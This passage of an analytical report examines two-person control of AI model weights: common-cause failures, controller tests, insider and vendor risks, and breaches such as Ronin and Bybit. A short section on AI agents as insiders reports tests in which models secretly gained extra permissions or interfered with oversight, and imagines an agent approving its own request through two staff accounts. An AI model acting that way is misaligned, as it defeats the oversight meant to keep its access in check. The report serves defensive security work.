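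This calculation treats failures as accidents that happen at a fixed rate, but an attacker looks for an event that defeats both factors and tries to cause it. Against a capable attacker, b may therefore be much higher than a company would estimate from its past failures.

### Programs written separately

Some software engineers relied on the assumption that people who work separately will make mistakes independently when they used N-version programming. In this method, several programmers each write their own version of the same program without consulting each other. All the versions run at once and the system uses the majority's answer, much as in an M-of-N quorum. By 1986, Airbus was using two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps on its A310.

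Knight and Leveson tested the assumption by having 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already undergone several million tests.

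Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened in only about 126, according to an estimate implied by the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report. One Irvine program failed fewer than one test in 1,000 overall, but it failed all 323 of the tests that one Virginia program failed.

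About half the faults affected two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* adds that programs also failed together because of seemingly unrelated mistakes in different parts of the code.

Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed in about 700 of every million tests, and a group of three that decided by majority failed in about 40. If the programs had been independent, the group would have failed in about one. In the common-cause calculation, a b of only 5% or 6% would raise the group's failures from about one to about 40.

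Several supporters of N-version programming objected that the students had worked too casually and that a more disciplined process would have prevented most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied that a NASA-led group, which included one of these critics, had reached the same conclusion with 20 programs and a process close to the one the critics favoured. They also stressed that they had claimed only that the independence assumption failed for their own programs.

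The experiment cannot be used to estimate b for access controls, because random radar data do not behave like an attacker. But it does show that separating people doesn't remove what they have in common. Two approvers who have never met may believe the same false story because they took the same security course. Language models have made it easier to produce extra versions of a program, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again. Versions written by one model may also share its mistakes.

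Failures of both factors together are too rare for a developer to measure independence by counting them. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 people have access to the weights and each of a person's two factors has a 2% chance of failing in a year. The chance of a year without any double failure is 98% if the factors are independent and 89% if a tenth of the failures have a common cause. A year without a double failure is therefore very weak evidence of independence. Similarly, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

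### The smallest set of controllers

A developer can learn more by examining how its controls fit together. Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers do not rely on chance to make redundant parts fail separately. They look for ways in which the parts could fail together and change the design. For access controls, one such test has three steps:

1. Write the access rule as a logical formula that shows which authenticators someone needs together (AND) and which are alternatives (OR).
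2. Replace each authenticator with everyone who can use, replace or reset it.
3. Find the smallest set of controllers that satisfies the formula.

Take the earlier case of an engineer and an approver who each log in with a security key and a PIN, and call them Maya and Tom. The rule is:

Maya's key AND Maya's PIN AND Tom's key AND Tom's PIN

Ivy, the identity administrator, can re-enrol all four authenticators. The second step therefore gives:

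(Maya OR Ivy) AND (Maya OR Ivy) AND (Tom OR Ivy) AND (Tom OR Ivy)

This simplifies to "Ivy OR (Maya AND Tom)", so the smallest set is Ivy alone. The table shows how the result changes under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Smallest sets that satisfy the rule | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Ivy can re-enrol all four authenticators | Ivy | 1 |
| Ivy can reset PINs but cannot replace keys | Maya and Tom | 2 |
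| Ivy administers Maya's authenticators, and Omar administers Tom's | Maya or Ivy, together with Tom or Omar | 2 |
| The same, but Ivy can give herself Omar's role | Ivy | 1 |
| Ivy and Omar must both agree to any re-enrolment | Maya and Tom; Ivy and Omar | 2 |
| Maya administers Tom's authenticators | Maya | 1 |
| Noor can use a break-glass account alone | Noor | 1 |

Dividing the administration between Ivy and Omar leaves four pairs of people who could get in, while requiring both of them to agree leaves only two pairs. When measuring the smallest groups that could get in, it therefore matters how many of these groups exist as well as how large they are.

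The second step is the hardest because it depends on what people can actually do, regardless of their job titles. If Tom leaves his key in an unlocked drawer, his officemates belong on the list for that key. If an outside company runs the identity provider, it may belong on the list for every authenticator. The third step is easier, at least for finding single controllers that could get in alone. For each controller, the developer assumes that everything it can use or reset is compromised, then checks whether that is enough to satisfy the access rule. For 200 controllers, this takes 200 checks. Checking every pair takes another 19,900, which a computer can do quickly.

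The developer can use the same formula to find which losses would lock everyone out. If nobody could re-enrol an authenticator, Ivy would no longer be a danger, but losing Tom's key would block all of Maya's requests. Requiring Ivy and Omar to agree to a replacement avoids both problems, provided both administrators can be reached.

Thiergart and colleagues address common causes of failure in one part of their draft standard. They require at least two encryption devices from different suppliers on every network link between facilities, so that a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the traffic. They also quote NIST's warning that such diversity adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes. For dual authorisation, the draft repeats NIST's advice to consider rotating the approvers to reduce collusion, but it does not require different people to administer the two approvers' authenticators.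 A company could therefore follow the dual-authorisation rule and still have an administrator in Ivy's position. However, the draft is partial, and Thiergart and colleagues expect developers to apply many other controls alongside it.

### Account access graphs

The controller test resembles a method developed for personal accounts. *User account access graphs* (Hammann et al., 2019) represents a person's accounts, devices, credentials and documents as points in a diagram, with arrows showing what gives access to what. Arrows of the same colour come from things that a person needs together, as in multi-factor authentication (an AND), while arrows of different colours mark alternatives, such as account recovery (an OR).

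*I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected* (Hammann, Crabb and colleagues, 2022) describes an email account that has a password but also allows recovery by text message. The owner's phone shows text messages in full while locked, so a thief with the phone can get into the account without knowing the password or unlocking the phone. The paper says an account has a backdoor when an attacker can get in by a recovery route but not by the normal login. Whether it has one depends on the attacker. A fraudster who persuades the phone company to move the number to a new SIM card can get in without the phone.

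People often miss such connections between their own accounts. Hammann and colleagues interviewed 20 people and found that they underestimated the importance of their most critical accounts and devices. A company has many more accounts, and no single employee is likely to know how they all connect, so it should base its formula on inspecting its systems as well as interviewing staff.

Researchers have also tried to use the graphs to score security. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings on the Security* (2024) gives a login that requires several methods the score of its strongest method. This is cautious because it gives no credit for additional independent factors. The controller test also considers the people and companies behind the credentials, since two strong credentials protect no better than one against someone who can reset both. Radomirović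 (2025), in *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs*, applies the graphs to organisations as well as individuals, and writes that attackers have stolen cryptocurrency by exploiting the kind of connections the graphs show.

### Five signatures from one company

One such theft defeated a 5-of-9 quorum in March 2022. The Ronin network, built for the online game Axie Infinity, had a "bridge" through which users moved cryptocurrency to and from Ethereum. Nine computers called validators held signing keys, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five of them.

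The game's developer, Sky Mavis, controlled four validators. A fifth belonged to the Axie DAO, an online organisation associated with the game. In November 2021, when heavy traffic was straining the network, Sky Mavis asked the Axie DAO for help, and the DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

According to Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022), Sky Mavis employees were under constant targeted phishing, and the attackers compromised one of them. From there they got into the company's systems and took control of its four validators, and the old permission gave them the fifth signature. They took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, in two withdrawals. Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach* put the total at $625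 million. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, based in North Korea.

Sky Mavis could produce five of the nine validator signatures by itself, so the smallest set of controllers that could meet the quorum had one member. Before November 2021, it would have had two, Sky Mavis and whoever controlled one of the other validators. Nobody could have found this change by reading the rule, which still required five signatures out of nine. The quorum would have been much stronger if all nine validators had been independent. With a 1% chance of compromise for each, the chance of losing at least five would have been about 1 in 80 million.

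Sky Mavis noticed the theft only after six days, when a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. It had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. An attacker who meets the quorum triggers no alert, because the signatures are valid.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) says Sky Mavis chose a threshold of five because some validators lagged behind the network. After the theft, it raised the threshold to eight (also reported in Fortune, 2022). An attacker with the same five signatures would now need three more. But withdrawals would stop if any two validators were unavailable, the kind of problem the lower threshold was meant to avoid.

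Ronin named its small number of validators as the root cause, and Sky Mavis planned to have 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. This diagnosis is incomplete because more validators help only if different parties control them. If Sky Mavis had controlled 11 of 21 validators, with 11 signatures required, one intrusion into its systems would still have been enough to obtain the required signatures.

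### An argument with four premises

When a developer claims that no single actor can get at its weights or tamper with its training runs, it relies on an argument with four premises:

1. Every route to the weights or the training run passes the check.
2. No one controller can satisfy the check.
3. No one controller can change the check.
4. The controllers do not fail together.

Together, the four imply that no single actor gains access, but that claim is unsupported if any one of them is false, however well the developer has established the others.

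To establish that every route passes the check, the developer has to find every copy of the weights and every way to start or change a run. These include backups, emergency accounts and the programs that routinely load the weights. The smallest-set test cannot detect a route that is missing from the formula.

The test covers whether one controller can satisfy the check. Ronin would have failed it, and so would the company where Ivy can re-enrol everyone.

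A controller who cannot satisfy the check may still be able to change it. For example, an administrator might reduce the number of required approvals from two to one, or add her own account as an approver. A formula that describes only the current rule would omit her. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs* (Arnaboldi et al.) extends access graphs to cover such changes, in which users or attackers add and remove credentials over time. A simpler solution is to include anyone who can change the rule single-handedly as another route in the formula. The developer then has to ask who can grant that power, as Saltzer and Schroeder did with O'Hara and his file.

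It is harder to establish whether controllers would fail together, because that depends largely on facts outside the computer system. Under the formula, Maya and Tom count as two controllers even if they are close friends, report to the same manager or would be fooled by the same caller. They may also use the same model of security key and so share its flaws. Schickora's pairs of officials would have passed the smallest-set test, since each official had a veto, but they completed more corrupt deals than officials who acted alone.

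A single attacker can defeat even fully independent controllers one at a time. At the illustrative rate of 2% a year for each of two controllers, the chance that both are defeated in the same year is 1 in 2,500. "No single actor gets in" therefore means that an actor must succeed separately against each controller, and the developer still has to make each success difficult. An insider with administrative powers, or an attacker who compromises a vendor that serves both controllers, may need to succeed only once.

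## When insiders control several factors

An outside attacker has to acquire all of a developer's authenticators, while an insider already has her own and may be able to get the others or persuade their holders to cooperate. With a borrowed key, one engineer can satisfy a check meant for two people. An administrator can reset an account to change whose key the check accepts. Two friends, or two people who obey the same boss, can both approve a request they should refuse, even though nobody has tampered with their authenticators.

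### An engineer with a colleague's key

Maya can request access to the weights, and Tom can approve it. If Maya has Tom's key and PIN, she can do both. She may have stolen them, or Tom may have lent them to her. For example, he might go on holiday while she is repairing a fault that requires access every day. If he leaves her his key and PIN, she doesn't have to find another approver, and neither of them thinks of it as an attack. While he is away, the log still shows two people, but anyone who tricks or bribes Maya can reach the weights without dealing with Tom.

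If Tom lends Maya the security key he uses to approve requests, the loan is harder to detect than a theft because he won't report the key missing. The developer can make lending harder by accepting approvals only from Tom's own company laptop, which he would then have to lend too. A key that unlocks with a fingerprint is also harder to lend, although some of these keys store several fingerprints, so Tom could enrol one of Maya's. Sending a message to Tom's phone after each approval would expose a theft but not a loan, because he would expect the message.

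The developer can also look for records that conflict, such as an approval from Tom's laptop on a day when he did not enter the building. This works only if staff don't lend their badges. If Tom is abroad and a friend scans his badge at the office, the entry system will record him as present. If the friend also uses Tom's key to approve a request, the false entry and approval records will seem to confirm each other. For rare and serious requests, the developer could require the approver to appear in person at a staffed desk.

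People probably lend keys mostly to save time. If Maya could get approval from any of several colleagues within minutes, Tom would have little reason to leave his key behind.

### An administrator who can add a key

Ivy, the identity administrator, does not need to borrow anything. She could use her ordinary powers as follows:

1. She registers a new security key on Maya's account and another on Tom's. A security key's PIN belongs to the device, so she also chooses both PINs.
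2. She logs in as Maya and requests access to the weights.
3. She logs in as Tom and approves the request.
4. She copies the weights and removes the two new keys.

Maya's and Tom's own keys keep working, so neither notices anything. The access log shows a request from Maya and an approval from Tom, though both are innocent. Only the record of new keys points to Ivy, so the developer should keep that record where she cannot edit it.

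Besides requiring a second administrator for every enrolment, the developer can impose a delay. For example, the system could reject weight requests from a newly enrolled key for three days while it notifies the account's owner and their manager through a channel that Ivy does not run. An engineer who really has lost her key would also have to wait, unless she had already enrolled a spare.

Other administrators have similar powers. Someone who manages the company's laptops may be able to install software on both Maya's and Tom's and take over their sessions. Someone who can create personnel records may be able to invent an employee whose account can approve requests. Neither would necessarily appear on a list of people with access to the weights.

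An administrator can also lock everyone else out. Terry Childs, the principal network engineer in San Francisco's telecommunications department, had legitimate administrative access to the city's fibre-optic network and denied the city administrative control over parts of it (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, 2026). A developer therefore needs a way to recover its systems without any one administrator's cooperation.

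### Two colleagues who agree

If Maya and Tom decide to steal the weights together, every login check will correctly let them through. The developer can still make it harder for Maya's request to reach Tom.

Suppose 50 people can both make and approve requests, and two of them are colluding. If requesters choose their own approvers, the pair succeeds on the first attempt. If the system picks one of the other 49 people at random, the chance of reaching the accomplice is 1 in 49, or about 2%. But a requester can try again after a refusal, and over 20 requests the chance of reaching the accomplice at least once is 1 − (48/49)²⁰, or about 34%. The system therefore has to count refusals. If it suspends a requester after three, the pair's chance of success falls to about 6%.

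The table gives the odds for other arrangements, assuming that honest approvers always refuse and nobody follows up on their refusals.

| How the system assigns the approver | Chance of success per request | Chance over 20 requests |
|---|---|---|
| The requester chooses | 100% | 100% |
| Random choice from 49 people, one an accomplice | 2% | 34% |
| Random choice from six specialist custodians, one an accomplice | 17% | 97% |
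| Random choice from four people on the night shift, one an accomplice | 25% | 99.7% |
| Two approvers chosen at random from 49 people, two of them accomplices | 0.09% | 1.7% |

The night-shift figure shows that a requester who chooses when to file can partly choose the approver. A published rota would be worse, since a requester could wait for an accomplice's turn. Rotating approvers breaks up settled pairs, but it only prevents planning if staff cannot predict the rotation. Requests that the requester cancels or lets expire should count as refusals. Otherwise the requester could withdraw a request whenever the system named an honest approver and file it again.

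Random selection does not improve the approver's judgement. If honest approvers let through 10% of well-disguised requests, a thief succeeds 10% of the time without an accomplice and about 12% of the time with one. Careless review may therefore be a bigger danger than collusion once selection is random. A randomly chosen approver may also know little about the work, so the developer could select randomly from people on other teams who understand the system.

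Halving the number of people with access from 50 to 25 cuts the number of possible pairs by about three quarters, from 1,225 to 300. If one pair in 10,000 would be willing to steal the weights, and each pair decides independently, the chance of at least one willing pair is about 12% among 50 people and 3% among 25. A requester with an accomplice is more likely to reach them in the smaller group, 1 in 24 instead of 1 in 49, but the combined risk from a single request still falls by about half.

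Some controls work regardless of how many people collude. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the systems that handle weights directly in isolated "Weight Enclaves", with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Staff could not write and run code interactively there, because every program would first have to pass testing and be cryptographically signed. A colluding pair would have to get a copying program through that process or carry a storage device out past other people.

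A developer can also install decoys, such as fake model weights. The version history of Anthropic's safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a non-binding plan from October 2024 to do so. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a decoy, so a request for one casts suspicion on the requester and on anyone who approves it. An engineer who knows which files are real will avoid the decoys, but an administrator exploring systems outside her own work might not.

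### Five levels of staff vetting

The odds above depend on how many employees would collude. Thiergart and colleagues try to reduce that number by assigning every job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for basic corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. The level depends on the job's access to the most sensitive models and to critical infrastructure.

| Level | Vetting and monitoring | Obligations added at this level |
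|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background disclosure form; periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form; closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and with referees | Acknowledgement of dual authorisation; notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews; intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

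The form imitates the SF-86, the US government's questionnaire for security clearances. Only SenL-5 staff could enter the hardened areas without an escort. The company would rescreen SenL-1 staff every 18 months and SenL-5 staff every 13 months. A custodian who accepted a bribe the day after her screening could work for more than a year before the next one, so the draft relies on monitoring in between.

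Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this would be enough against the most capable states. In their draft, they call private vetting "inherently limited" and list the need for government help as an open question. A company can consult only the sources the law allows, which presumably exclude intelligence files. They suggest that developers might need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements with the government, or new laws. They also cite the limits of vetting as a reason for dual authorisation, which still offers some protection if vetting has missed one disloyal employee.

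Government vetting fails too. Pistillo and colleagues list several insiders with access to highly classified information, including Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, and Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency. Hanssen concealed his spying for decades. The list can't show how often vetting fails, because the spies that vetting turns away rarely become famous.

The rarity of disloyal employees also makes warning signs hard to interpret. If two of 2,000 employees were disloyal, a screening process that flags 80% of disloyal people and 5% of loyal ones would flag about 100 loyal employees and one or two disloyal ones. A flag would be a reason to look more closely, but very weak evidence of guilt. NIST's guidance, which the draft reproduces, reports compelling evidence that disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede some types of insider crime.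 But an approver who keeps refusing her manager's requests may also look disgruntled. A developer that removed such people could end up with more compliant approvers and weaker control.

### Whom Anthropic's safeguards cover

Few developers have said publicly which insiders their safeguards are meant to stop. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) does so in a footnote. The ASL-3 safeguards cover "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights, but not "sophisticated" insiders, who have access or can request it. They also do not cover insiders compromised by a state.

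The word "sophisticated" describes access here, rather than skill. A new engineer who can request the weights is sophisticated, while an expert hacker in the sales department is basic. The definition gives odd results for some of the insiders described above:

| Insider | Category | In scope? |
|---|---|---|
| A salesperson without access who steals Maya's and Tom's keys | Basic | Yes |
| Maya, who can request access and borrows Tom's key | Sophisticated | No |
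| Maya and Tom acting together | Sophisticated | No |
| Ivy, if she can enrol keys but cannot request access | Basic if read literally | Apparently yes |
| An executive who cannot request access but can order Maya and Tom to get it | Basic if read literally | Apparently yes |

Ivy and the executive fit badly because the definition covers access that a person has or can request, but not access that she can create for herself or obtain through others. Anthropic may well have meant to exclude both. (The footnote also leaves it unclear whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders.)

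Anthropic broadened the exclusion in May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3. According to the company's version history, earlier versions had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic describes the change there as a minor revision, but it removed the promise to protect the weights against ordinary employees with access to them.

The policy also excludes some states and a few very capable private groups, because Anthropic expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This reasoning does not easily apply to insiders, because a dishonest engineer could sell the weights to a criminal or terrorist group that the policy is meant to stop. A better defence of excluding insiders is that a company already has strong commercial reasons to vet these employees and keep their number small, and that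 promising to stop them would have been unrealistic.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to the chief executive, but only once models cross a high threshold. Models would cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or had helped to double the pace of AI progress. At that point, a developer should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the most access could not use its models to do much more catastrophic harm.

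Anthropic says it cannot commit to this recommendation unilaterally. Its own plan for this threshold relies more on using AI to search its development records. A search may catch Maya and Tom, but possibly only after they have copied the weights. It would be less effective against an executive who could tell the investigators to stop.

### An executive who commands the approvers

An executive with no key to the weights may still obtain them by telling Maya to file a request and Tom to approve it. Under the controller test, there would still be two controllers, because only someone who can use, replace or reset an approval counts as one, and giving an order does not qualify. But if Maya and Tom fear for their jobs, the order may work just as well as direct control of their approvals.

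Requiring more approvers helps only if the executive cannot choose them. Suppose five custodians hold the keys to the weights and each has a 60% chance of obeying an improper order, independently of the others. The executive succeeds 68% of the time if any three can release the weights, and 8% of the time if all five must agree. But if he can dismiss those who refuse and appoint others, he will probably succeed eventually under either rule. A developer could therefore require its board to approve any change to the list of custodians, and give custodians a direct way to report improper orders to the board.

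The danger grows as models take over more of a company's work. A leader with an improper plan normally needs many employees to carry it out, and any of them might refuse or tell someone. If models do the work instead, fewer people have to know. The leader might use an internal model with fewer restrictions than the public version, or have a model secretly trained to serve his interests. Anthropic mentions less restricted internal tools and unauthorised changes to models as problems that a developer's safety argument must address.

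One objection to binding the chief executive is that every company needs someone who can make decisions. A divided group of custodians could delay an urgent repair. Directors, courts and customers also hold the chief executive responsible for the company's conduct, which is unreasonable if she can't direct its work. And limiting her power gives more to someone else, such as the head of security, who may be no more trustworthy.

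These are good reasons to let an executive decide what the company does, but she doesn't need personal control of the weights to do that. She can choose which model to release, allocate computing power and order a shutdown without being able to copy a model or change it in secret. The custodians would check that a request followed the agreed procedure, not judge the company's strategy. If they thought an executive was misusing the procedure, they could take the dispute to the board. This arrangement would sometimes cause delays, and it would fail if the board simply supported the chief executive.

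Anthropic's rules divide some of this power. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If that decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the risk unavoidable, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. The board must also approve any changes they propose to the policy. Staff can report violations anonymously, and at least one board member receives any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer. These rules make an improper order riskier to give, but they cover company decisions and would not technically stop Maya and Tom from obeying one.

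The same policy sets strict independence requirements for outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports. Reviewers, and anyone above them in their own organisation, may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers also should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. No employee could meet these requirements, so even if approvers inside a company are independent of one another, they are not fully independent of the people who run it.

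### AI agents with staff credentials

Pistillo and colleagues argue that AI models with authorised access should count as insiders. US government definitions of insider risk include unwitting harm, so an AI system could qualify without malicious intent. But most of these definitions refer to people, so programmes built on them may overlook AI. Pistillo and colleagues write about government agencies and their contractors, but AI developers also give AI agents access to sensitive systems.

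They go further and call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. That seems too strong, because much of their evidence comes from controlled tests, in which models have secretly gained extra permissions or interfered with oversight. They acknowledge that models may not act this way in ordinary use.

An agent can weaken two-person control without any harmful aim. If Maya and Tom both let the same agent work through their accounts, it could file a request as Maya and approve it as Tom just to finish a task quickly. The controller test should therefore list the agent beside every authenticator it can use, and treat copies of one model as a single controller unless there is good evidence that they would not fail together. Requiring Tom to touch his security key for each approval would stop the agent from approving requests alone, provided he reads each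 request first.

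## When vendors control several factors

A vendor that runs a developer's login service can do most of what Ivy, the identity administrator, could do, often for thousands of customers at once. A dishonest employee of the vendor could misuse that power, as could an attacker who breaks into the vendor or a government that can give it orders. None of them needs help from anyone at the developer, so the controller test has to include vendors.

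### What one supplier may run

A large cloud company can sell a developer almost everything that protects its model weights from theft. The right-hand column of the table gives the worst case for each service.

| Service | What it does for the developer | What the company running it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Login service | Confirms who Maya and Tom are | Confirm an impostor as Maya or Tom |
| Key store | Releases the weights' decryption key under set rules | Release the key without an approval |
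| Storage | Holds the encrypted weights | Copy the encrypted file |
| Host machines | Run the model, with the weights decrypted in memory | Read the weights from memory |
| Logs | Record who did what | Delete or withhold the record |
| Building access | Determines who can reach the servers | Let someone in to tamper with a server |

Cloud companies divide these powers among many teams and restrict their own staff, so one employee could rarely use them all. The controller test still counts the company as a single controller at first, because an attacker who gets deep enough into the company, or an executive who runs it, may be able to bypass these internal divisions.

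### Buying from one company or several

If a developer encrypts its weights, a thief needs either the encrypted file and its key or access to a machine that holds the decrypted weights. The key store releases the key when the login service confirms that Maya made a request and Tom approved it. It also releases the key to servers that prove they are running approved software, a process called attested key release.

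If one cloud company supplies all these services, it can get the weights on its own in several ways. If the developer tries to fix this by moving its login service to a second company and its key store to a third, two of the companies can each still get the weights on their own. The login company can confirm an impostor as both Maya and Tom, and the other companies' systems will then hand over the file and the key. The cloud company can still read the weights from memory.

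The table shows what it takes to do better. It counts only suppliers, and it leaves out the makers of the security keys.

| Arrangement | Smallest sets of suppliers that can get the weights | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One cloud company runs everything | The cloud company | 1 |
| A second company runs the login service, and a third runs the key store | The cloud company; the login company | 1 |
| The same, but the key store checks signatures from Maya's and Tom's security keys itself | The cloud company | 1 |
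| The same, and the weights are only ever decrypted in memory that the cloud company cannot read | The key company or the chipmaker, together with the cloud company or the login company | 2 |
| The same, but the cloud company also designs the chips | The cloud company | 1 |

When the key store checks the security keys itself, the login company can still pose as Maya and download the encrypted file, but it cannot get the decryption key. Protected memory then removes the cloud company's easiest route. It also makes the chipmaker a controller, because the chipmaker could get the decryption key by vouching for a server that is not running the approved software. The last row is realistic, since Google and Amazon both design AI chips and rent them through their own clouds.

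Separate suppliers may also share a supplier. If the login company and the key company both rent their servers from the cloud company, the cloud company may be able to do anything either of them can. Thiergart and colleagues ask developers to investigate their suppliers' own suppliers, including fourth and fifth parties. This may be difficult because a developer has contracts only with its direct suppliers.

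Hosting the model with several cloud companies does not provide this kind of protection. In February 2026, Anthropic listed its main commercial models as available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly. More hosts provide more computing power and reduce disruption if one of them fails. But if each host holds a usable copy of the weights, a thief can target the least secure one. If each of three hosts independently had a 1% chance a year of a breach that exposed the weights, the chance of at least one would be about 3%. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects weight security to become harder partly because it keeps adding computing capacity at providers whose security is unevenly developed.

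### The signing key stolen from Microsoft

When an employee logs in, the identity provider issues a token, a signed digital pass that other systems accept as proof of who she is. Anyone who has the provider's signing key can make a valid token for any user without logging in.

In 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft linked to China used a Microsoft signing key to break into organisations' email. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its software meant that tokens signed with the key also opened organisations' email. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found in 2024 that the group had compromised the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary.

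The attackers skipped the login without defeating the victims' authenticators, so a victim with a security key and a strong PIN was no safer than one with a weak password. This violated one of the four premises, that every route passes through the check, and the customers could not have discovered the violation by inspecting their own settings. If Maya and Tom both log in through one identity provider, a thief with its signing key could forge both the request and the approval.

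The Board reported that Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys by hand in 2021, after the procedure caused a major outage, and had no automatic system to take over. The old key therefore kept working long after Microsoft should have retired it. Microsoft has never established how the group got the key. It first suggested that the key had leaked in a file created by a system crash, but later said it had found no such file containing the key.

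The US State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, because the department paid for more detailed logs and had written its own alert for unusual access to email. Customers on cheaper plans did not have those logs. Microsoft has since given more customers access to them, but a developer that depends on one vendor for both its logins and its logs still has little chance of detecting a failure the vendor has missed. Sending a copy of the logs to a separate system helps, but the copy can only contain what the vendor chose to record.

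### A flaw inside YubiKeys

In September 2024, the security firm NinjaLab disclosed a flaw in cryptographic software from Infineon, which made the chips in many YubiKeys, a popular brand of security key. Someone with the right equipment and physical possession of an affected device could extract a private key, make a working copy, and return the device to an owner who might never know. NinjaLab said the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level certification evaluations.

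Yubico, which makes YubiKeys, had already replaced Infineon's software in new devices. But owners can't update the software on a YubiKey, so they had to accept the risk or buy a new one. The flaw also affected Yubico's small hardware security module. A developer could therefore have bought security keys for its employees and a module to guard its encryption keys, counting them as two separate protections, when both had the same flaw.

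This was a much smaller failure than the theft from Microsoft. The attacker needed the device, expensive equipment and considerable skill, and for some accounts the owner's PIN or password. He would have had to get hold of Maya's and Tom's keys separately to forge an approval. The shared flaw made each theft more useful and harder to notice, but it did not let an attacker compromise both keys at once.

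A developer can reduce this common-cause risk by giving requesters keys with one chip and approvers keys with another, so that an attacker needs a flaw in both designs. Giving every employee one key of each make, with one as a spare, increases the risk because either key opens the account and the attacker can pick the weaker one. Choosing different brands is not enough, since other companies used the same Infineon software.

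### The screen that Bybit's signers shared

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Any transfer from the wallet required signatures from several people, who signed through an interface supplied by another company, Safe. According to Safe, the attackers compromised the machine of one of its developers and used this access to present a disguised transaction. The signers believed they were approving a routine transfer, but their signatures gave the attackers control of the wallet.

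The Ronin attackers obtained the signing keys, whereas the Bybit attackers got the rightful holders to sign for them. Each Bybit signer was a real person with their own key, so a controller test that listed only the people who held or could replace the keys would have counted several controllers. The test should also list whoever determines what an approver sees. Safe's interface would then be listed for every signature, so the smallest set of controllers able to produce the required signatures would have one member.

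An AI developer could face the same problem if Maya and Tom use one vendor's approval software. Tom might see a request to read a log file and press his security key, while the software uses his signature to approve copying the weights. To prevent this, the developer can have Tom's signature cover the exact request and show him that request on a separate device running different software. The request has to be displayed in a form Tom can understand, because if he sees only a long string of characters, he will probably learn to approve whatever appears.

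The vendor may also be able to change the check itself, which would break another of the four premises. A company that runs approval software as an online service can usually update it for every customer at once, and an update could introduce a hidden exception to the two-person rule. A developer that runs the software on its own machines can require two of its staff to review each update before installing it. The delay may leave a known flaw open, so the developer needs an emergency procedure here too.

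### Contractors who used Mythos Preview

The contractors who obtained an Anthropic API key in April 2026 also gained access through suppliers. According to ai.rud.is, the flaw was in a data-collection platform, and the contractors' requests ran through a vendor's environment instead of Anthropic's main public service. Anthropic reported this as unauthorised access to models, including Mythos Preview, and not as a theft of weights, and said the incident exposed no customer data.

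For 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026, traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback vendors, whose workers help train and test models, ran without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the vendors, had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so prevention and detection failed together. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

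Two-person approval for weights would not have prevented either incident, because nobody asked for the weights. But a developer could apply the same idea to vendors' access by requiring two people to approve any exemption from a safeguard, and it could make each exemption expire. It should also keep the switch for a filter separate from the switch for its log. Anthropic has since set requirements for outside partners to meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards against cyberattacks.

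### Are cloud staff insiders?

When Microsoft began offering Anthropic's Claude models in late 2025, a critic argued publicly that Anthropic was breaking its own security policy. The argument had four premises:

1. Anthropic has promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Claude's weights, and any of them could have such a team.
3. A senior executive at one of them could give the team physical access to the servers.
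4. A competent team with physical access could extract the weights.

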